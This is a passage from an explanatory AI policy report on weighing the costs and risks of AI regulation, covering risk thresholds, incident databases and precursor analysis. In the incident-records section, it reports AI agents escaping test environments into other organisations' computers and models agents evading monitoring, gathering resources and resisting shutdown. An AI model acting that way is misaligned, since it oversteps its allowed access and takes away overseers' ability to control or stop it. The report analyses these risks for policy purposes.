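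The cost figures were also disputed. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first draft in December 2020. It approved a revised version in March 2021 but said the report still didn't clearly justify its cost estimates or give their sources. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, the European parliamentarian Axel Voss (2022) questioned the assumption that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and face the main costs. If the true share were 30%, the total cost would be about three times as high, though the law would also protect people from more systems.

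According to CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the Commission's supporting study, the think tank Centre for Data Innovation used the study to produce figures that led to headlines about a $36 billion cost to Europe's economy. Costs are much easier to turn into a headline when an assessment quantifies them but describes the benefits only in words.

### Setting a limit on risk instead

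Some industries avoid much of this difficulty by setting a maximum acceptable risk and requiring companies to stay below it. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so the cost of further safety measures still matters.

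*Affirmative safety* (2024), citing the nuclear regulator, reports that American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives a limit for meltdowns of 1 in a million per year, but cites no source. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, wants national authorities to approve a numerical bound on major harm before companies can deploy certain powerful systems.

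AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. For instance, a company might add safeguards once its system can help a novice make a weapon. Such a threshold describes what the system can do, but not how likely anyone is to be harmed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on the risk of harm, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage. Few companies seem ready to set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers.

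The main objection to risk limits is that nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to enforce them. A reactor operator can test pumps and valves and draw on decades of failure records. An AI company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 by choosing slightly more optimistic assumptions, and a regulator would struggle to prove those assumptions wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to inform decisions, including where to set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for them.

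Risk limits borrowed from other industries can also be far too loose. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of damage to a reactor core may be tolerable, because such damage need not kill anyone. The same yearly chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of $340 billion a year in American lives alone. The limit must also cover the whole industry. If ten companies each create an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the same disaster, the chance that it happens within a decade is about 1%.

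Many developers instead compare a new system's risk with that of an existing one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let total risk rise unnoticed. If each system is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* describes how government agencies in other dangerous industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk and make companies show that they meet it. This would suit AI better than letting each company choose its own limit, even if the first official numbers were rough. A limit determines whether a company may proceed, but the government can't use it to decide how to divide $300 million, except by favouring whatever brings companies below the limit most cheaply.

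### What incident records can support

Records of real failures might replace some of the guesses. Two of the main public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, contain hundreds of incidents drawn mostly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The collections show that particular kinds of failure happen and can suggest what to test for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen, because journalists report unusual or dramatic cases and miss many others.

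Companies' own records also have gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Calculating a failure rate also requires data on how much the AI is used. If reports double while use triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third. Requiring companies to report both failures and usage could produce reliable rates for common problems within a few years.

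The records from 2025 and 2026 include cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. These cases show that some safeguards fail in practice, and with better reporting they could be used to estimate how often that kind of failure happens. They can't directly show how often catastrophes happen, because there have been none. The absence of a catastrophe over such a short period isn't reassuring either, because three years without one is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 63%.

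Nuclear safety analysts face a similar problem and use precursor analysis. They take a real event, such as a failed pump, and use the failure rates of the remaining safeguards to calculate the chance that it would have led to a damaged core. If two safeguards remained, with failure chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, the event had a 1 in 5,000 chance of damaging the core.

To do the same for AI, suppose ten agents a year escape from test environments. Monitoring has a 10% chance of missing each escape, an agent it misses has a 5% chance of obtaining enough money and computing power to keep running, and there is then a 1% chance that nobody can shut it down. Each escape therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000.

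That result treats the safeguards as independent, but an agent able to evade monitoring and gather resources may also be good at resisting shutdown. If its chance of resisting shutdown is 50% rather than 1%, the yearly risk is about 1 in 40. An incident database could supply only one number in this calculation, the ten escapes. Estimating the others requires a causal model and tests of each safeguard, and Ziosi and colleagues find little evidence on how well AI safeguards work in real use.

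Better incident reports would help build that model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can trace how a failure developed. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical sectors count near misses as incidents.

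### Choosing and reviewing

On this evidence, the government has a better case for combining the measures than for spending everything on research. Incident reporting is cheap, can reduce ordinary harm and would supply some of the numbers missing from the other two appraisals. Audits need good detection methods, so they are worth more if the government also funds research on those methods. A $140 million research programme could still pay for the most promising projects, and the government could release the money in stages. Someone with strong reasons to think that research does ten times as much good per dollar should reject this split, but would need to show where the estimate came from.

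Officials should also count the companies' costs. Companies pay $500 million of the $600 million that audits cost, so counting only public money makes audits look six times as cost-effective.

The last step is to decide in advance what would change the plan. The EU's review board made this point in 2020 when it told the European Commission to explain what success would look like and how to measure it. For audits, the government could track the share of planted faults that auditors find and how often a bad result delays a release. For research, it could have independent testers check whether the new methods work on systems the researchers have never seen. If either audits or research do badly after two years, the government can move the funding elsewhere.

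Incident reporting is harder to judge, because a successful scheme will probably make AI look more dangerous at first. If companies had 1,000 near misses a year and reported 10% of them, the public body would receive 100 reports. If the scheme raised reporting to 60% while near misses fell to 500, the body would receive 300. Reports would have tripled even though near misses had halved, and a minister who looked only at reports would conclude that safety had become three times worse. The government should therefore check a sample of companies' logs each year to estimate how many incidents go unreported.
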